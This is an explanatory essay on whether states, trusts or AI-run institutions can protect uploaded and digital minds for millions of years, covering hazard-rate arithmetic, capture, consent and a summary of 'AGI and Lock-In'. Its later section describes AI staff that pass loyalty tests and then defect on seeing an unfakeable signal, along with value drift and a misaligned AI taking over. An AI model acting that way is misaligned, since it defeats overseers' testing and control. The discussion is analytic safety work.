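# Whether institutions can be relied on to protect digital minds over very long periods

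## Digital minds and what can go wrong with their protectors

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computers and has interests of its own, so things can go well or badly for it. Engineers might build one from scratch as an artificial intelligence, or they might scan a particular human brain and emulate it in software. A mind emulated this way is called an upload (older texts say "em" or "whole brain emulation"). Every digital mind depends on its protector, which is the state, company, trust or AI system that controls or guards the computers on which it runs or is stored. Software does not grow old, so a digital mind could need a protector for thousands or millions of years, and people who have considered this disagree on whether any protector could serve that long.

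*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers 2014) describes three ways to upload a mind. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze a brain, section it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. In gradual uploading, tiny devices each learn to imitate one neuron and then replace it, until the whole brain has moved onto a computer. Nondestructive uploading would read a living brain in the same detail from outside, but Chalmers did not see such technology coming soon. Many people expect the destructive method to come first. Because that method leaves no body to return to, the upload would depend entirely on its protector.

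An emulation reproduces the internal causes of a person's behaviour, so by this standard a chatbot that talks like a dead relative is not an upload. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there was none.

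Nobody has uploaded a human being. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have put an emulation of a whole fruit-fly brain into a virtual body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, argues that nobody has uploaded even a fly, because the wiring maps behind such models omit the exact strength and delay of each connection. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses measures about one cubic millimetre. In May 2026 the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put a human emulation a few decades away.

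People disagree about whether any present AI system has interests. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) allowed that digital minds might already exist to a very limited extent. Biological theorists of consciousness would reject that, because they hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious. Functionalists hold that the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the material. Chalmers leans towards the functionalists. To argue that uploads can be conscious, he imagines replacing a person's neurons one at a time with devices that behave in exactly the same way. Consciousness would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced, fade away while the person went on insisting that nothing had changed, or stay. He finds the first two very hard to believe. The argument assumes that a computer can duplicate a neuron's behaviour perfectly, and it does little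 to settle whether language models are conscious, since their organisation was never copied from a brain.

Chalmers is much less sure that an upload would be the same person as the original, and says he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive procedure. That doubt matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to upload, but less for protection, because an upload's capacity to suffer does not depend on whether it is the same person. People debating who could protect digital minds assume that those minds have interests to safeguard.

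### Copying, pausing and speed

Whoever controls the computers running a digital mind can do far more to it than a guardian or jailer can do to a human being, whose body limits what is possible. They can copy the mind exactly, pause it for a century, restore it to yesterday's saved state, edit it, run it fast or slow, and keep it running without biological ageing.

Copying and pausing can make digital minds easier to protect. Backups in several cities can keep a fire from killing a mind, and pausing a mind can get it through a power shortage. But the ability to copy, pause and edit minds also removes protections that human victims have usually had. A human prisoner remembers what happened and may one day testify, but a captor can erase a digital mind's memories by restoring it to an earlier state. An inspector would learn little by asking a mind how its keepers treat it, because they may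 have edited it to say that all is well. A paused mind cannot object to anything or notice that it has a new guardian.

Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could run at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware, because computer clocks already tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. Governments and companies rise and fall in calendar time, so a faster mind experiences more during each year that its protector lasts. At 1,000 times human speed, a mind would need only 1,000 calendar years of protection to experience a million years.

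But any lapse in protection also lasts longer for the mind by the same factor. If the guards lose control of the building for a weekend, the mind inside can experience more than five years under the intruders' control. Running a mind faster also costs more money, because it takes more hardware. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that, up to speeds well above a human's, doubling a mind's speed takes close to twice the hardware.

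### Loss and capture

Loss is the failure in which every copy of a digital mind is deleted or never run again. Capture is the failure in which someone who will mistreat the mind gains control of at least one copy.

Loss is close to death as people know it, and it can happen without malice. Shulman and Bostrom expect that economic pressure could push owners to erase "obsolete" minds very often and give the hardware to newer ones that earn more. War could also destroy digital minds. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* predicts that uploads might all live in a few giant cities, and Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few big bombs could then wipe out the entire population.

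Capture has no close human counterpart. When people are held by someone who hates them, their suffering ends when they die, if not before. A captor who holds a digital mind can restore it from a saved state each time it breaks down, run thousands of copies at once, and speed them all up. Shulman and Bostrom add that engineered minds might be capable of misery outside the human range. Capture can therefore be worse for a digital mind than losing its future, because it can lead to a future worse than none, with no natural limit on how long it lasts.

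Keeping more copies of a digital mind is the obvious way to guard against loss, but it makes capture more likely. Suppose ten protectors hold one copy each. Over some period, each has a 10 percent chance of losing its copy and a 1 percent chance of letting it fall into the wrong hands, independently of the others. The chance that all ten copies are lost is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. The chance that a captor gets at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single copy. Real protectors would not fail independently, since one war can affect them all, so the chance of losing every copy is much higher than one in ten billion. But extra copies still give a thief more places to try. A thief may also copy the software and leave the original in place, so the protector might never find out.

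### How protection ends

Hanna, an invented example, is a retired bridge engineer who becomes an upload at 81. She runs in a data centre owned by a republic whose constitution forbids copying, editing or running an upload without its consent. A public trust pays for her electricity, and a paused copy of her is stored in a vault in another city. Her protection can end in at least four ways.

A new regime may repeal the law that protects uploads, even if the building, the technicians and the files all stay as they were. Once uploads count as state property, the government might delete Hanna and clear the vault to save power, which would be loss. It might instead lease her to firms that want an engineer who never sleeps and whom they can reset every evening. That would be capture, and officials could sign the leases without feeling that they were being cruel.

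A foreign state that never promised Hanna anything may conquer the republic while the constitution is still in force. As the army approaches, the guards can erase both copies of her, which destroys her for certain to prevent a capture that was only likely, or they can leave her running and hope the conquerors treat her well. If they have time to wipe the data centre but not to reach the vault, they will have killed the Hanna who was awake and left the other copy to the enemy.

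The protector itself may turn hostile. Suppose the republic stands and the law remains on the books, but the ministry that runs the data centre comes to see uploads as a threat, perhaps because some of them backed the losing side in a political quarrel. If an AI system runs the centre, its aims might shift gradually over centuries until they no longer include Hanna's welfare. Hanna is worse off here than in a conquest because the hostile party already holds the files and passwords, decides who may visit, and controls security that keeps out inspectors as well as thieves.

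A protector can also decay or run out of money. Suppose the trust's investments do badly. Slower minds need less hardware, so the managers cut Hanna to half speed, then to a tenth, and then pause her until the trust's finances recover. They don't recover, and nobody replaces the ageing drives. Hanna may then be lost through neglect, but a bankrupt trust also has creditors, and a liquidator could sell the drives to the highest bidder with Hanna still on them.

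A person might live through one or two such upheavals, but a mind that does not age would keep facing them. Even a small yearly chance of failure adds up over a life with no fixed end.

### An early discussion

In 2011 a contributor to an online forum asked whether it was possible to prevent the torture of ems, or emulated minds. An article about cruelty among gamers had prompted the question. Many players enjoy tormenting the simulated characters in *The Sims*, a game about running a household, and the contributor thought this was harmless in itself but revealed something about what people like to do. The contributor's default worry for ems was a programming error in an AI, but they thought deliberate cruelty by ordinary humans or other ems was also extremely likely.

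The boldest reply proposed a benevolent AI that would act as the operating system for all the matter in the solar system and supervise every computation in it. Another participant saw an ordinary problem of law enforcement, which police and courts would handle, though an underworld would persist as it does with other computer crime. The same participant suggested technical defences, such as making an upload physically impossible to copy, or giving it such control over its own experience that a hostile party could do nothing to it except delete it. For many people, that protection would be reason enough to want the second design, even though it would not save the upload's life.

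Another idea was to change human nature so that fewer people wished to hurt anyone. But sadists would not volunteer for the treatment, and people who had become gentle would fear those who had not.

The most detailed scheme was an association open to anyone who accepted its rules. Members would deal only with one another and submit to surprise inspections of their computers. The association would expel anyone who mistreated ems, and would use force to keep outsiders from acquiring the technology to make ems. One critic replied that the association could achieve little without a broad consensus against torturing ems. Another imagined the same rules applied to the abuse of children, spouses and pets, and did not expect to see such a body any time soon. Police can enter a home when they have grounds for suspicion, but they do not conduct random searches, which the scheme required. The comparison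 damages the case for the scheme, because neighbours who might hear a child cry would not hear a program being mistreated on a private computer.

A more hopeful participant thought education could keep the problem from becoming worse than existing cruelty to humans. The participant argued that players torment game characters because they know the characters aren't conscious, and that most would stop if they understood that a character was. Others pointed out that people abuse animals, children and prisoners despite knowing that their victims are conscious. Another participant doubted that anyone could define torture for software, or find out whether a given program amounted to torture without running it.

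The participants had little to go on except analogy, and they were debating whether any safeguard could work at all. They hardly discussed how long one would keep working. Yet even an inspection regime that worked for two centuries, a great success by human standards, might cover only a small part of the life of a mind like Hanna's.

There are four main positions on whether institutions can protect digital minds over very long periods. Pessimists hold that every protector eventually fails, so any mind that depends on one will be lost or captured if it lasts long enough. Others think human history is a poor guide, because institutions run by advanced AI could keep to their purpose for millions of years. A third group would trust institutions as little as possible and build the protection into the software, using encryption and tamper-resistant hardware that a later owner could not override.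 A fourth holds that digital minds will be safe only if they have power themselves.

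## The case that every protector eventually fails

A danger that people can ignore over one lifetime becomes hard to escape if they face it every year without end. Pessimists about protection build their case on this. A reader of Hanson's *The Age of Em* set it out on an online forum, starting from five premises:

1. An upload can go on existing for an unlimited time.
2. Anyone with access to an upload's files can copy them, and so steal the mind.
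3. Uploads keep their human traits indefinitely.
4. Some people are cruel, some of the cruel hold power, and in certain circumstances anyone can behave cruelly.
5. Uploading will not abolish the power that some people have over others.

The reader concluded that, as time passes, the chance that some copy of any upload will fall into the hands of a cruel controller approaches one. That copy might never be released, and because the controller could run many copies at once, the suffering could grow without limit.

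The argument is stronger if it relies less on sadists. Hanna's protection could end through a new regime, a conquest, a hostile ministry or a bankruptcy, none of which requires anyone to enjoy cruelty. Her protector, and every later protector that inherited her, would have to rule out all four to keep her safe for ever.

Even so, the five premises do not make failure certain, because they don't specify whether the yearly risk stays the same or falls, and the conclusion depends on which it does.

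### If the risk stays the same

The hazard rate is the chance that a protector fails in a given year, if it has survived until then. If this rate is a constant k, the protector survives one year with probability 1 − k, two years with probability (1 − k)², and t years with probability (1 − k)ᵗ. It lasts about 1/k years on average.

Suppose the republic that guards Hanna has a 0.1 percent chance of failing each year, so it would last about 1,000 years on average. It has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, a 37 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000. For a 99 percent chance of protecting her for a million years, its chance of failing each year would have to be about 1 in 100 million, which is 100,000 times lower.

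A good record does not help under these assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022), a machine-learning paper that reviews the standard formulas, identifies a constant hazard rate as the only memoryless one. With a constant rate, a protector's chance of lasting another century is the same however long it has already lasted. If the republic has stood for 5,000 years, Hanna is no safer next year than she was in its first. The standard theory also assumes that the chance of survival shrinks to zero over time. That is reasonable for light bulbs, but pessimists have to prove that it is true of protectors.

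If Hanna runs at 1,000 times human speed, the republic has a 37 percent chance of lasting long enough for her to experience a million years, provided the risk of its collapse in each calendar year doesn't rise. But if the people who might overthrow the republic are fast uploads too, politics also speeds up. The economist Bryan Caplan raised this problem in a 2016 exchange with Hanson on the website Econlib, out of concern for ordinary humans living alongside uploads. If each generation of uploads has only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing the humans' property, and uploads live through millennia in one human year, the chance of a seizure in any human year is around 40 percent. Hanson answered that he had offered humans a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

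Slow minds do worse still, because they experience less time before the next upheaval. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson expects that uploads will retire to very slow speeds, which cost almost nothing, and that the instability of the civilisation around them will limit how long they live. If Hanna's trust runs her at a tenth of human speed, she faces ten times as much political risk for each year she experiences.

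Nobody has measured the yearly chance that a protector of digital minds will fail. An essay on the same forum guesses at a figure for a related case, in which a very capable AI tries to keep some state of affairs in place indefinitely. It puts the yearly chance of that state ending between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion, with roughly even odds that the true figure lies in that range. The higher figure comes from the 99.999 percent reliability that engineers aim for in telephone and electrical systems. The author admits that this target limits how long a system may be down in a year, rather than its chance of stopping for good. The lower figure is little more than a hunch that AIs might be far better than people at preventing catastrophes.

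A range that wide is compatible with almost any view. If the chance of failure is 1 in 100,000 a year, a protector has about a 0.005 percent chance of lasting a million years. If it is 1 in a trillion, the chance of lasting that long is 99.9999 percent. The author added that the true rate could lie above the range, because an AI might choose to end the arrangement, and Hanna would then lose her protector just as she would if a disaster destroyed it. Greater intelligence would help the AI survive disasters, but it might also lead the AI to find a better use for its resources.

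### If the risk falls

Suppose instead that Hanna's protector has a 10 percent chance of failing in its first century, and that this risk halves in each century that follows. Its chance of surviving is 0.9 after one century, 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 after two, and 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 ≈ 0.834 after three. Because the risk keeps halving, the product levels off at about 0.81. The protector therefore has about an 81 percent chance of never failing, even though it could fail in any century.

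Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, measures total future risk in "years at risk", the number of years something would have to spend at its initial risk to face as much danger as it will in its whole infinite future. For a risk that halves each century, this is 200 years. If the initial risk is 10 percent per century, the chance of surviving forever is therefore 0.9², or 81 percent.

A protector's chance of lasting for ever depends on its total hazard over all future time. If that total is a finite number H, the chance is e⁻ᴴ, which is above zero, but if the total grows without limit, the chance is zero. In the halving example the risks add up to 10 + 5 + 2.5 + ... = 20 percent, and e⁻⁰·² is about 0.82, close to the exact answer.

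Even if a risk keeps falling towards zero, it can fall too slowly to prevent eventual failure. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) considers an endless succession of hazards with probabilities 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of surviving the first two is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, the first three 1/4, and the first 99 1/100. In ordinary arithmetic, the chance of surviving them all is zero, even though each hazard is less likely than the one before.

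The table gives the survival chances of four protectors that all start with a 10 percent risk in their first century.

| Risk in later centuries | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years | For ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero | zero |
| Is 10% divided by the number of the century | 74% | 59% | 37% | zero |
| Halves each century | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
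| Halves each century, but never drops below 0.1% | 81% | 74% | 0.004% | zero |

The second protector is certain to fail eventually, but it has a better than one in three chance of lasting a million years. So a proof that every protector eventually fails may be little help in predicting whether a particular one will last as long as anybody cares about. The fourth protector's risk falls at the same rate as the third's until it reaches a minimum of 0.1 percent a century, or about 1 in 100,000 a year. Over a million years, even that minimum makes the fourth protector almost certain to fail. Someone living in the thousandth year would find it almost impossible to tell whether the third or the fourth was protecting them.

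Pessimists can argue that some minimum risk always remains, because any finite precaution leaves some random events that it cannot stop. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, start from this problem and show that copying can get round it where the danger is loss, because the chance of losing every copy at once shrinks with each one added. To keep the chance of lasting forever above zero, though not necessarily high, the number of copies has to keep growing, but only as fast as the logarithm of time. If each copy had a 10 percent chance of destruction every year, and someone promptly replaced destroyed copies, about six copies would be enough after a million years and about nine after a billion.

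The proof holds only if any danger that threatens all the copies at once also shrinks towards zero. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such shared dangers to matter most in practice. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet. If one event has any fixed yearly chance of destroying everything, the chance of surviving for ever is zero however many copies there are. Copying also doesn't protect against capture. Unless security improves faster than the copies multiply, copying Hanna to protect her from loss makes her more and more likely to be captured.

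A protector that cannot rely on numbers has to get better at foreseeing danger, and Eubanks uses a simple game to show why this is hard. A player gains a year of life by acting on a safe turn and dies by acting on a deadly one. Odd turns seem safe, and a player who notices this does well for 998 turns. But odd multiples of 999 are deadly, so the player dies on turn 999. The player could not have learned this from the earlier turns, and a protector may be just as unable to foresee danger after a thousand peaceful years.

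These difficulties do not prove that the hazard must stay above some minimum. Optimists reply that better technology could remove one danger after another, and *AGI and Lock-In* claims that institutions run by advanced AI could pursue their goals for at least millions of years. Probably nothing can protect a mind forever, since Sandberg and Armstrong point out that matter itself may one day become too unstable to store information. The main disagreement is over whether the hazard can fall far enough, and soon enough, for institutions to protect a mind for a million or a billion years.

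### Capture and release

Even with a constant hazard rate, capture is not certain, because the mind may be lost before anyone captures it. Suppose Hanna faces a constant 0.1 percent chance of loss and 0.01 percent chance of capture each year. One of the two will eventually happen, and the probability that capture comes first is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1), or about 9 percent. Better backups would raise that figure. If they cut the yearly chance of loss to 0.01 percent, capture would come first half the time. The near-certainty in the forum argument depends on the assumption that the mind survives until somebody steals it.

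In a later discussion, another forum participant pointed out a weakness in the claim that release may never come. If everything possible happens eventually, a captive should eventually escape. A captor's regime can go bankrupt or lose a war just as a protector's can. Pessimists who say that a captor might hold on forever accept that some regimes can last, so they need to explain why protective regimes cannot.

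The argument may not depend on captivity being endless, though. A captor who keeps power for only fifty years can put a mind through 50,000 years of experience by running it at 1,000 times human speed. The mind may not be freed when the captor loses power either, since the next owner of the files could be just as bad or could delete them.

### How much cruelty there would be

Hanson replied to the forum argument. He wrote that people troubled by the total amount of torture should be troubled by any growing future, and should want civilisation to end. Those who care about the proportion can relax, he argued, because torture is not usually profitable, so most uploads' experience will be free of it. Even rich sadists could make torture only a small fraction of that experience. *The Age of Em* makes a similar point about slavery. Hanson expects competition to push uploads' wages down almost to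 the cost of running them, which would leave slave owners little to gain.

Hanson argued that threats of pain motivate people only in routine physical work, but Caplan thinks this is true only of workers who are free to quit. He cites the Soviet nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of death and built Stalin's bomb quickly. He adds that harsh quotas usually backfire on slave owners because the owners cannot tell how much each slave can produce, and so punish people pointlessly. Owners of uploads copied from a few well-known originals would have much better information. One weapons programme is thin evidence, and its scientists were also patriots working on a problem that interested them. But if Caplan is even partly right, the firms that lease Hanna in the earlier example might find it profitable to frighten her.

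The original contributor had a different objection to Hanson, which was that a good average does not help the copy that is suffering. By Hanson's reasoning, the contributor said, one could make up for starvation in poor countries by giving more pleasure to rich Americans. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of compensation is possible. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* asks whether any amount of good elsewhere could outweigh the extreme suffering of trillions of beings who make up a small minority of a vast future population. But in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defends adding up harms across people, even when each harm is tiny and the alternative is one person's torture. Someone who adds up harms this way may add up benefits too, and would then find Hanson's answer more reassuring.

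Another participant complained that the argument contained no estimates. Uploads might outnumber sadists by dozens of orders of magnitude, the participant said, and because running a mind always takes resources, the sadists could not torture most of them. The contributor replied that 1 percent of people are psychopaths, that about 1 percent suffer a violent crime each year, and that an efficient upload might need only the 20 watts that a human brain uses. At that rate, the contributor reckoned, an American household's monthly electricity would run a mind for a century. In fact, 900 kilowatt-hours would run one for 45,000 hours, or about five years, but using that much every month would still keep about sixty minds running continuously. The first uploads would need vastly more power, so torturing minds would take this little electricity only if engineers eventually matched the brain's efficiency.

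None of these figures measures how often people are captured. Most violent crimes are nothing like kidnapping, and most psychopaths never hold anyone prisoner. In the later discussion, a participant observed that the same reasoning would apply to biological humans who had stopped ageing, yet few people would conclude that all of them would eventually be captured and tortured. During the era of tribal warfare, a person had a real chance of being enslaved, and many societies have since almost eliminated that danger. This is some evidence that hazards can fall, although it covers a very short time compared with a million years. Uploads are also easier to steal than people, because a thief can copy a file without having to overpower or feed anyone.

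Several participants thought that the argument included suffering but left out joy. A kind owner can run many happy copies, just as a cruel one can run many miserable ones. If we use the earlier figures of a 0.1 percent yearly chance of loss and a 0.01 percent yearly chance of capture, Hanna can expect about 909 good years, followed by a one in eleven chance of captivity. If a captive year is as bad as a free year is good, the two balance when captivity would contain 10,000 years of experience. A captor who ran 1,000 copies of her at normal speed would reach that total in ten years.

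Counting joy as well as suffering can justify uploading, but only if captivity has a limit or is extremely unlikely. Even then, many people would not give the two equal weight. One forum participant preferred an even chance of a hundred happy years or a hundred years of torture to the same gamble with a million years of each, because each extra happy year is worth less to him than the last, while each extra year of torture is worse.

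### Deciding whether to upload

People who fear capture will be free to refuse the scan if the technology ever arrives. The argument therefore bears only on whether to be scanned, and gives nobody a reason to end a biological life early.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) borrows a definition on which someone is vulnerable to another person if they lack something they need in order to flourish, can get it only from that person, and cannot stop that person from withholding it. Adults accept this kind of dependence when they board a plane, but they do so by choice and for a few hours. An upload could be dependent for as long as it exists, and it cannot consent beforehand because it does not exist yet. The consent of the person being uploaded may be enough if the upload will be the same person. But Chalmers has doubts about that, and if they are justified, the person consenting is accepting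 a risk that will fall on somebody else.

Chomanski tests the ethics of making uploads with a story in which a genie lets a man named Balthasar bring a frozen embryo to life. The condition is that Balthasar will always hold a remote control that can change the resulting person's character or kill them. Chomanski thinks it is acceptable for Balthasar to agree if everyone in his world can be relied on to act justly, but not if people there delight in each other's suffering, since they would corrupt any institution set up to restrain them. The real world lies between the two, and Chomanski concludes that making uploads is acceptable only if institutions can keep people from exploiting them. To protect a mind that does not age, those institutions would have to restrain people born thousands of years from now, about whom someone deciding today can know almost nothing.

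The decision to upload would be less frightening if uploads had the right to end their own run. Hanson expects that they usually will, and one forum participant called this right essential once immortality is possible. A person could then try life as software without committing to a million years of it, because an upload that found its existence unbearable could end it.

The right would be much less useful against capture. It depends on the protector's law, so it would disappear with the protector. Hanna could try to use it before an enemy arrived, but she might be paused at the time, or a hostile ministry might have edited her to feel content. She would also have to reach all her copies, and there could be many, since Hanson thinks uploads could afford to archive themselves every five minutes of experience. Even a lawful keeper could abuse the right by pressing an expensive mind to give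 up, or by claiming that it had asked to. A sensible law would at least require the keeper to offer a long pause first, which the mind could reverse, though its files could still be stolen during the pause.

Some uploads might be unable to decide for themselves. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the work on backup copies, told Gizmodo that an emulation might have rights and yet have a life not worth experiencing, or be unable to express its wishes. He asked whether its keepers should then switch it off or store it indefinitely. In a passage quoted by the bioethics site BioEdge, he argues that if it would be wrong to withdraw life support from the biological person, it is wrong to do the same to the emulation. He accepts that this could leave keepers responsible for many incurable patients. Keeping those patients would also expose them to any later failure of protection. But the alternative is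 to let keepers judge which minds are better off deleted, and the keepers would save money on every deletion.

The forum contributor went further and asked whether altruists should prevent other people from ever being uploaded, whether or not those people agreed. Most people who replied disputed the reasoning, but a few objected to imposing such a choice on anyone. One wrote that nobody is in a position to decide what risks others may take. Another did not want anyone to defend his future in this way and promised to fight back. The contributor compared the proposal to discouraging people from smoking, but smokers are free to ignore a campaign against smoking.

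The argument is too uncertain to justify overriding anyone. It depends on an unknown hazard rate, on the assumption that this rate will not fall, and on a view about how joy and suffering compare that many thoughtful people reject. Acting on it by force would do certain harm to prevent a harm that might never happen. The participant who raised the possibility of escape suggested working to reduce the risk of mass suffering instead, for example by supporting research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

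## The case that AI-run institutions could last for millions of years

Optimists accept the arithmetic of hazard rates but expect the rates to fall very far. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this case in detail in *AGI and Lock-In*, first published in October 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. The paper argues that once AGI exists, people could build institutions that competently pursue a chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

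An important feature of society is locked in when it has become very unlikely to change for a very long time. Finnveden and his co-authors define lock-in by what a very well-informed observer could predict, such as somebody who had watched millions of civilisations like ours. Before lock-in, this observer would be unsure how the feature would turn out in the long run, but afterwards only a few outcomes would still have a real chance. By this definition, the protection of uploads in Hanna's republic could be locked in even if officials could legally repeal it, as long as they almost certainly never would.

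### Why past regimes fell

Governments have tended not to last. Finnveden and colleagues think this is weak evidence that AI-run institutions would also fail, because the things that brought down earlier governments might stop happening. They discuss four such causes and do not claim the list is complete.

Outsiders can destroy a regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their native allies destroyed it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without attacking it. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because it would have no outsiders. None has ever existed, but the authors point out that one has been technically possible only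 for a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence against one arising in the future.

Leaders also grow old, and their successors want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. AI systems need not age, and better medicine might stop humans from ageing too. But Sandberg found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, most dictators lose power for other reasons, and an ageless ruler would not rule much longer unless those were dealt with too.

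New technology can change what people value. Farming led people to live in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once a civilisation reached technological maturity, meaning it had invented every major technology. Even before then, the authors doubt that any invention would let a powerless faction overthrow an already dominant coalition.

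The last danger is rebellion. Rebels win when soldiers and police join them or stand aside, or when they can defeat those who stay loyal. AI guards that shared the institution's goal would not change sides, and an institution with enough of them would be too strong to defeat.

This is a good reason not to apply the lifespans of human states directly to AI-run ones. But even without the old causes of failure, an AI-run state might have new ones. For example, if every official is a copy of the same AI, one argument could corrupt them all, whereas human officials differ in temperament and upbringing, so an argument that corrupts one may not persuade another.

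### Storing a purpose

A written constitution preserves its authors' words but not how they would have answered questions they never considered. *AGI and Lock-In* gives the example of the Bible, whose authors did not record enough of their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technologies raise. It proposes storing whole minds instead. An institution could keep emulations of its founders and consult them. It could also train an AI on the founders' intentions, have it discuss a wide variety of difficult cases with them, and store that AI with a large record of what they believed.

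Digital error correction would protect the stored minds from decay. The simplest method is to keep several copies of every bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. A rough calculation for a petabyte (a million gigabytes) assumes that the institution keeps five copies of each bit and corrects them daily, and that each copy has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, a rate based on ordinary computer memory. An error gets through only if at least three of the five copies flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³, or 3 × 10⁻³². A petabyte has 8 × 10¹⁵ bits and a billion years has 365 billion days, so the chance of even one uncorrected error over that period is about 1 in 10,000.

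Fires and earthquakes damage many bits at once, so the whole archive needs copies in different places. If the institution keeps five sites, each with a 0.1 percent chance of being destroyed on any day, and replaces any destroyed site within a day, the chance that at least one site is always working for a billion years is about 99.96 percent. The institution would need 25 times the original storage in total, which would be a heavy burden for all its data but a light one for a few essential minds.

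Computers can also make errors while running. To prevent this, several machines can perform each step and pass on the most common result. Doubling the number of machines roughly squares the small chance of a mistake, so a calculation with w operations needs only about w log w operations with this protection.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is reasonable for damage from cosmic rays but not from war. It also assumes that somebody supplies electricity and replaces worn-out drives for a billion years. It therefore shows that an institution need never forget its purpose while it keeps working, but not that it will keep working.

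### Keeping the staff loyal

Even a perfect record of the founders' wishes is useless if officials ignore it. In the scheme that Finnveden and colleagues describe, AI systems do all the essential work because they can be built to pursue the institution's goals, while human staff also want money, status and comfort. Nobody yet knows how to build such systems reliably, and Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that people know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling one another.

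They think lock-in requires solving only a relatively easy version of the alignment problem, because AI at about human level would be enough. A dominant institution could ban rival systems, so its own could be slow and expensive, and engineers could study them for as long as they liked. Founders might also settle for AI that mostly shared their values, since the alternative is to hand power to one generation of heirs after another. If people fail to solve even this version before AGI becomes widespread, the authors expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, and Hanna would then depend on systems that had never intended to protect her.

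An AI that starts out loyal may still undergo value drift, a gradual shift in the aims of an institution or AI system away from its original purpose. Error correction cannot prevent this, because an AI has to keep learning in order to do its job, and learning changes it. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions. An AI's might be too, in which case engineers could not protect its goals by keeping them in a separate file while everything else changed.

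The main defence against drift is to reset the AIs often to a state that the institution has already tested. An AI that needs long experience for its work could keep its memories, but copies with less exposure to what it had studied would have to approve each of its plans. For a hard or especially important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which would have had no time to drift.

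The institution could also test its AI staff in simulated crises to see whether they would betray it. A disloyal AI might behave well until it saw something the testers could not fake, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. The paper therefore suggests close supervision whenever an AI encounters something new to it. Another hope is that supervisors will be able to inspect an AI's internal workings for signs of disloyalty. According to the paper, it is more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could eventually build AI transparent enough to inspect.

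Majority votes protect against random drift. Suppose the institution puts a question to 11 copies of an AI, each with an independent 5 percent chance of having drifted. The chance that at least six have drifted is about 6 in a million. But if a misleading argument has a 5 percent chance of fooling all the copies together, the chance of a wrong decision is still 5 percent, however many copies vote. Briefing the copies differently might reveal the problem, but only if the argument is less persuasive under some briefings than others.

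If an institution feared such arguments enough, it could stop its AIs from thinking about them. The paper describes an extreme version that halts progress in philosophy, and a further one that also halts technological and social change. One reader objected that nobody could build a filter to catch every argument that exploits a flaw in the AIs' own reasoning. Someone replied that the institution could be absurdly cautious and keep almost all its AIs to narrow practical jobs, though they thought this was a bad idea. Such restrictions would also be dangerous for digital minds, because the institution protecting them would be avoiding the thinking it needs to recognise new ways of harming them.

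### Defence and its limits

*AGI and Lock-In* assumes that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance. In its scenario, most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. The institution could then build loyal AIs in far greater numbers than any opponent and watch everyone who might become a threat.

Local disasters would not matter much to an institution with copies of everything it needs around the world. Global natural disasters are rare, and they endanger civilisation mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the sun for a few years. An AI civilisation could survive that if it had sources of energy other than sunlight. In a few billion years the expanding sun will make the Earth uninhabitable. To last longer than that, an institution would have to move into space, so it could not halt technological progress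 before it had the technology to do so.

Aliens are the main exception, since they might already be more powerful than anyone from Earth at first contact. The paper cites models in which first contact is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour the existence of aliens.

"AGI and Lock-In" treats its arguments about storing information and defending a dominant institution as solid. It is less confident that AI can be aligned and kept from drifting, because it finds no convincing objection but cannot rule out every possible source of drift. It is especially confident about millions of years on Earth, since an institution could last that long by letting everything stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, the paper considers it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and at the very least 20 percent likely that this is feasible.

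These estimates cover only whether such an institution could be built if enough powerful people wanted it. Someone deciding whether to be uploaded would also need to estimate the chance that anyone will build one and the chance that its purpose will include protecting digital minds, then multiply all three.

### Rulers and constitutions that do not die

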